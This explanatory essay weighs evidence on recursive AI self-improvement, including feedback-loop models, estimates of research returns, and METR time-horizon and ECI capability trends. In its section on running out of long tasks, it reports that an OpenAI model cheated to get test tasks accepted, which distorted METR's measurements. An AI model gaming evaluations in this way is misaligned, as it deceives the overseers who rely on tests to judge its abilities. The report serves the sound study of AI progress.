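
Ord thinks each round of improvement very likely has a minimum time, which differs between kinds of improvement. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, while better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

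Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time. They assumed that training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up, and that some software improvements go into shortening them. Their results barely changed, but the test set no minimum length for a training run.

A minimum time for developing each new model could slow progress a great deal. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling about every 11 days. If improvements came only from new models that take three months to develop, each model would need to bring eight doublings, a 256-fold improvement, to keep that pace. Improvements that need no new training run could provide some of that gain between models.

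Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. He divides how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity by how much harder it makes the next improvement. In the basic model, this ratio equals r. If the ratio is 2 and a round of improvement takes three months, a small extra gain can at most double every three months. More computing power or more researchers can bring growth closer to that maximum, but only shorter rounds can raise it.

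Burtsev also shows that the threshold may apply to the industry as a whole. Suppose that a gain of 1 at one company leads, in the next round, to a gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at its only competitor, and vice versa. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But across the two companies, each gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1.1, so the gains grow from round to round. An estimate of r for a single company could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on companies learning from one another.

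Progress can be too fast for people to manage even without an asymptote. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and never speeds it up further. Society would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Hardware is unlikely to stand still when AI takes over the research, and its growth makes even an r below 1 important. If the stock of hardware keeps growing at a steady rate, the number of AI researchers rises with both the hardware and the software. The growth of software then settles at a steady rate too:

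software doublings per hardware doubling = r ÷ (1 − r)

Software eventually doubles once for every doubling of hardware if r = 0.5, and four times if r = 0.8. So feedback that is too weak to sustain itself on fixed hardware can still greatly amplify growth from other sources.

AI could also speed up hardware growth. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops besides the one through software. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other it speeds up the full chain of chip production as well. They expect these loops to start more gradually than a software explosion but think they could still reach very high speeds.

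Past returns to chip research have been high. Eth and Davidson report that computing power per dollar doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these figures may be too high, because factories also improved through experience and larger scale. Even so, the main obstacle to AI rapidly improving itself through better hardware may be the time needed to build things, not a shortage of ideas.

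In the widest loop, better technology raises output across the economy, and firms spend part of that output on the chips, factories and power stations needed to run more AI researchers.

In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed how automation could lead to explosive growth. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, the source of his three-year estimate, also includes chip research and rising investment in computing power. In the model, AI takes over tasks gradually.

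In a simple version of the loop, output is A × K^a, where A is now technology in general, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and a is capital's share of income. The number of workers is fixed, and firms invest a constant share of output. When technology doubles, output rises, so firms invest in more capital, which raises output again. Eventually, capital doubles 1/(1−a) times. If research effort is proportional to capital, this leads to r/(1−a) further doublings of technology. Growth accelerates if r/(1−a) is above 1.

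When r = 0.5, progress slows down in the software-only case. It still slows down if capital receives a third of income, because each doubling of technology leads to only 0.75 of another doubling. If machines took over so much ordinary work that capital received 60 percent of income, each doubling would lead to 1.25 more doublings, and growth would accelerate. Automating factories and offices could therefore make growth accelerate even when automating research alone would not.

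This loop would have a much longer generation time than one through software, because people or machines have to construct buildings and make equipment. If each round of construction took two years and doubled the stock of hardware, the stock would grow by 41 percent a year, and ten doublings, to 1,024 times the starting level, would take twenty years. With three-month rounds, ten doublings would take two and a half years.

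## Are the measured feedbacks strong enough, and what could hold them back?

In the autumn of 2026, economists tried twice to work out from public data whether AI speeds up its own development enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that it probably did not yet, though the feedback was getting stronger. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) found that recent trends were close to the borderline for a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone.

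### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3 percent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. The main loop in AI research has three:

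1. Better algorithms make AI models more capable.
2. More capable models increase the amount of effective research.
3. More research leads to better algorithms.

With a fixed supply of chips and people, progress keeps speeding up if the product is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The elasticity of step 3 is r, the returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For step 1 they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises this score by about 4.5 points, the same as doubling training compute does in Epoch AI's data.

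Nobody has measured step 2 well, so they calculated how large it would have to be. When r is 1, research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at the same rate. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research productivity, which requires an increase of about 15 percent per point, or nearer 17 percent if the gains compound. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

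They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or 9 percent per point. At that rate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

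Almost every number in this calculation could be wrong. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to 4 percent per point.

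Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same amount, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model, by one estimate. If labour has that weight in research, making it four times as productive raises research effort by only 59 percent, or 3 percent per ECI point. The writer Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

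But the 9 percent figure is an average over 16 points, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their estimate is reasonable evidence that no such acceleration had begun by the middle of 2026, but it gives no firm idea of how far away one is.

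### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, starts from a flaw in the basic model of research. In that model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and separates two kinds of progress:

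- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency too.

An intelligence explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability, because the slower of the two determines the pace in the long run. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks without supplying any more labour.

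For each kind of progress, he calculates a return that works like r and has to be above 1. For efficiency, the compute AI needs to do the same work has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing it. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still had to do. Because the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others, automating them has a large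 effect, and his central estimate of the return is 3.45.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for his six inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli's 49 percent is the share of simulations that explode when he draws the inputs from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

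Efficiency matters most because its central estimate is close to 1 and researchers disagree widely about its growth. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning all five other inputs together.

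The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured lengths take people more than four hours, and the 60 percent figure depends on the distribution of their lengths. If Tadepalli had included every task over one hour, the return would have dropped from 3.45 to about 1.4. None of the measured tasks took more than 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months.

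### Why the two answers differ

The two estimates apply to different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes the long-run direction of growth as AI takes over nearly all the tasks. Both could be right, because the feedback could be too weak today and become strong enough later.

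Cunningham and colleagues count both people and computing power as research effort, whereas Tadepalli counts only staff. If he included the compute that companies use for experiments, his measure of research effort would have grown faster, and his estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. He treats this alternative as one end of a range because his model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers.

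Cunningham and colleagues estimate AI's effect on research from people who use AI, with few assumptions about how research works. Tadepalli needs more theory but can use a longer record. Both assume that relationships observed during years of rapid growth in chips and staff would still hold if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues' result gives more direct evidence about the present, but Tadepalli's shows more clearly which measurement would help most.

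### How fast do algorithms improve?

Both calculations depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, and the estimates vary enormously.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | Tadepalli |
| Compute needed to train small language models | 1.5 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
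| Compute needed to train the largest language models | 2.5 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Only the training improvements that help at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | Tadepalli |
| All stages of model development, in two studies | 3.5 and 10 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | Tadepalli |
| Compute needed to train image recognition | 2.5 times | Tadepalli |

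If algorithms improve tenfold a year and the other inputs are right, r is about 2 and Cunningham and colleagues' threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent. Their 9 percent estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The lowest figure in the table comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular improvements. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The improvements that work at any scale produced a combined gain of only about 2.6 times. If Tadepalli had relied on that figure alone, his efficiency returns would have been about 0.1.

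Some past algorithmic gains may have depended on ever larger training runs, which is a problem for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only up to a limit set by training compute. At that limit, AI researchers could invent better methods and gain nothing from them until somebody built more data centres.

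They also offer the reply that companies may have found methods that suit huge models because they were building huge models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. Gundlach's results show where past gains came from, which may not predict what researchers would find if they were looking for methods that suit small training runs.

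### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need to test their ideas, usually by training a model. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and only 10 percent on the final training of released models. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

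How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits output. Above 1, a company can get by with less and less of one input if it has enough of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace compute. When they counted only experiments on the scale of the largest current models, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero, so they couldn't. Depending on the measure, a shortage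 of chips would either hardly matter or stop an explosion altogether. The data covers only four companies and can't show which measure is right.

Limited compute could hold back research even if labour can partly replace it. An automatically generated summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds in research. At that weight, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises research effort by only 26 percent. This cuts the returns to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which the summary puts below 1.

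Better researchers might need fewer experiments, though. They could choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller models and stop failing runs early. This would work well if results from small models carried over to large ones, but Gundlach's findings suggest that they often do not.

AI companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. A simpler option is to ask managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

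### The time it takes to retrain a model

Ord's minimum time for each round of improvement depends partly on how long it takes to train a new model.

On fixed hardware, a company can shorten a training run by using less computation, but the model will be worse. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, halving the length of a run lowers the model's score by about 4.5 ECI points, and doubling algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount. A company can therefore use each doubling to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, but not both.

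An AI developer could also move chips from experiments to the final training run, since experiments use most of its research compute. The run would finish sooner, but the AI researchers would have fewer chips for testing their next ideas.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human researcher, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. That would shorten the thinking between training runs but not the runs themselves. Long training runs therefore delay completely new models more than they delay improvements that need no new run.

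### Running out of useful data

Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may be progress in data, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it is. Developers have learned to filter out bad text from the web, and they spend heavily on specially made examples for the later stages of training. Filtering gives a large benefit, but only once. If Millidge is right, AI that only wrote better training code would miss the main source of past gains.

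A 2024 study of language models reached a more optimistic conclusion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found that most algorithmic progress has helped models get more out of the data they already have, so a shortage of data need not hold them back. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement because AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

AI can also make its own training material. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks in a simulated setting that scores each attempt automatically. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of these settings as companies have now. This should help much more with programming than with skills such as judging a business plan, where someone still has to know which answers are good.

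### Tasks that only people can do

Economists call a task that holds up all the others a weak link. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the whole economy in a 2026 paper on automation subtitled "How weak links tame the growth explosion". Their model is similar to Tadepalli's model of AI research, which shows how strong the effect could be.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks with unlimited compute, and all the human researchers move to the other 10 percent. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, total research can rise at most tenfold, the same limit Thorstad described for a process in which one tenth stays slow. If extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage elsewhere, the limit is higher. It is about 370-fold with the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses, 0.61.

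Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli took his value from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy and let it vary from 0 to 0.83. A field that depends on a few good decisions about what to study could have an elasticity near the low end of that range.

Weak links stop an explosion only if they are permanent. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate forever if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. If 5 percent of tasks stayed out of AI's reach permanently, the acceleration would eventually end, but total research could still grow 20-fold if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, and more than 2,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.61.

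### Each gain costs more

According to Noahpinion's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also fitted a model of recursive self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

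A rise in the resources needed for each further gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. With unchanged algorithms, each additional ECI point takes about 17 percent more training compute than the one before, so the resources needed per point would rise even if research were not getting any harder. Ideas can also get harder to find while r stays well above 1, as happened with computer chips.

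The spending figures show how much recent progress has relied on money. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that after METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, sceptics argued that the company's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster. If so, part of the speed-up would end when the spending stopped growing.

Spending will have to slow at some point, because it can't grow faster than the economy forever. Local opposition may slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because communities opposed them.

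### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of its own development much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, periods when progress accelerates and then slows.

Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times more efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Someone who measured progress early would see rapid gains and might expect them to continue.

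A spurt also ends when a method gets close to its limit. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, better programming can at most double its speed.

In a test published in July 2026, METR saw something like this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed had cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may get further before levelling off.

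If AI later learns to improve the part holding everything else back, another spurt can begin. A long series of spurts could look much like steady acceleration.

### Fast progress in only some fields

AI research might accelerate without AI improving as quickly at everything else. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability. Economic growth depends on broad capabilities, such as managing a project or treating patients. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics.

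Patel's argument for an explosion fits this pattern. He thinks AI research is like mathematics, because AI can try huge numbers of ideas and check the results. AI has improved very quickly in fields like that. If he is right, AI could soon become excellent at AI research, but this would not show that it will become as good at work that can't be checked quickly.

Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), compares this situation to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. Demand for the advice would be far too small, and the skill would not carry over enough to other jobs. He adds that if AI had greatly raised programmers' productivity, economists would expect the total pay of programmers to have risen noticeably, and it has not. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also argues that automating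 AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, so an automated laboratory that selected models for their test scores could end up with models that were good mainly at tests.

A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is optimizing only for benchmark scores and discovers a way for models to learn from very few examples during use. Such a model could learn a new job much as a person does, even if nobody had built an automatic test for that job.

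## How fast are AI systems gaining on human performance?

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) come up in most arguments about the pace of AI. Both public series have risen fast, though the time horizon has become much harder to measure as models have improved.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, some tasks have no reliable human times, so for these it uses experts'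 estimates or times from quality checks.

An AI model then attempts every task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The same curve is easier to read as odds:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^s

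H is the time horizon, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and s sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that chance is 50%.

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two points make s about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 66 percent of one-hour tasks and 26 percent of eight-hour tasks.

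On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a horizon of about two hours doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

### From half a minute to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the models in this table. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

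| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5 has a longer horizon here than in METR's first report because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The new set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. In March METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from reacting too strongly to a few results. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, about a month of progress at the recent rate.

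The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019. The January update, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, gave these figures before the March correction:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
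| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the same update, puts recent growth at about ten times a year. The difference between 10 and 17 times a year corresponds to a difference of only about three weeks in doubling time. The essay also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing so once it makes up a large share of their budgets.

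### Errors in the human times

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Such a sample could make every horizon in the table wrong, but it has less effect on the growth rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measures how uncertainty about human times affects the results by including it in the calculation. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the growth rate the same.

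An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually completes, to locate the 50 percent point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 of 228 tasks that take people 16 hours or more, and Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the lengths of long tasks are more often guesses. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of more than a year's progress at a doubling every four months.

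Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes broke the rules to get a task accepted. Metavert reports three results:

- 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure
- about 71 hours if it leaves out the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could understate what the model would have achieved without cheating. Leaving out the runs where it cheated could overstate it, because the model may have cheated most often on tasks it could not otherwise finish.

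*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with new evidence on publicly available models. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Longer tasks should help to distinguish between the newest models. But if METR has to estimate how long people would take, the time horizons could still be very inaccurate.

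### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI is less likely to run out of hard tasks, because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as models master the old ones. It combines the results in roughly the way that examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and steepness. The statistical model predicts each score as:

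score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on the benchmarks used for both. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A later estimate, for the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) compares this rate with 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Among released models, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6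 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. These differences are too small to show a new acceleration.

### Steady or accelerating?

A steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, it would double every 4.3 months, close to the four-month doubling time that METR's chart has shown for recent models.

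Growth in the time horizon also sped up around 2024. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every six months, and 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 3.4 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, but even if its true horizon were only 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be 4.7 months, still shorter than before.

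Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to think AI progress accelerated more than these figures suggest. He re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1 fell in the easy range, while the faster growth since then has come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

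It is much less clear that progress sped up again in 2026. Lee points out that the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 could be a statistical accident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the results of public models could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models show real acceleration. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus writes that Mythos Preview is close to the existing trend on the ECI.

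The public series is best read as showing one acceleration around 2024, followed by roughly steady exponential growth. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025. It fitted much worse than an exponential. That test covers only about the first year after the acceleration, so it can't rule out faster-than-exponential growth since then.

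### Half the time is a low bar

Marcus objects that a graph of 50 percent success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He notes that there are no results at 95 or 99 percent. Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Mythos Preview manages tasks of about 4 hours at 80 percent reliability and at least 16 hours at 50 percent.

Time horizons are much shorter at higher required success rates. If GPT-5's curve held up to 99 percent, its horizon there would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99 percent horizon to grow at a similar rate too. If METR is right, high reliability on long tasks will come later than the main chart suggests,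 but horizons will keep growing.

Reliability matters more when answers are harder to check. A lawyer may not notice an invented court case until it is too late, while a programmer can easily rerun a failed program. Some newer benchmarks take reliability into account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test that asks each question about financial spreadsheets and reports five times. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

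### Test tasks and real work

METR can score its test tasks automatically because they have clear goals and answers that a program can check. According to Witkin, the tasks also differ from most jobs in that they don't involve working with or competing against others, seldom limit the resources a worker can use, and rarely penalize a single mistake. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. AI's success rate also falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

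METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several powers of ten.

OpenAI has better evidence about one kind of real work, because it tracks how often AI agents complete tasks for its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates for tasks the agents completed on their own:

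| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to these four numbers gives a rough time horizon for research at OpenAI. It rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 percent estimate extends the curve well beyond the data, but Naam finds a similar pattern. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

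Naam concludes that the popular charts overstate what AI can do in practice. The 80 percent horizons he derives from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from different ways of setting task lengths. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well could be up to ten times as fast. If the company figures assume someone who knows the work well, the remaining gap could be as small as three- or fourfold.

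OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks its staff choose to give agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer work, which would hide some of the progress. The figures are still good evidence that AI has become much more useful for research in 2026, and that success on a well-defined test exaggerates how often people can leave AI to work alone.

Results differ greatly by type of research work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those involving launching one, and 25 percent of those involving writing the code that runs finished models.

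### Where AI beats the best people, and where it doesn't

AI has been far ahead of the best people at chess and Go for years, and mathematics may be next. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A short newsletter item is weak evidence for such an extraordinary result. If the proof holds up, Claude and a human partner have solved a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

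AI is not yet close to replacing the best people in the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest. Since May 2024, human contributors have helped cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the fast code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

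METR used these results to estimate the budget at which human labour starts to produce more improvement than an AI for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

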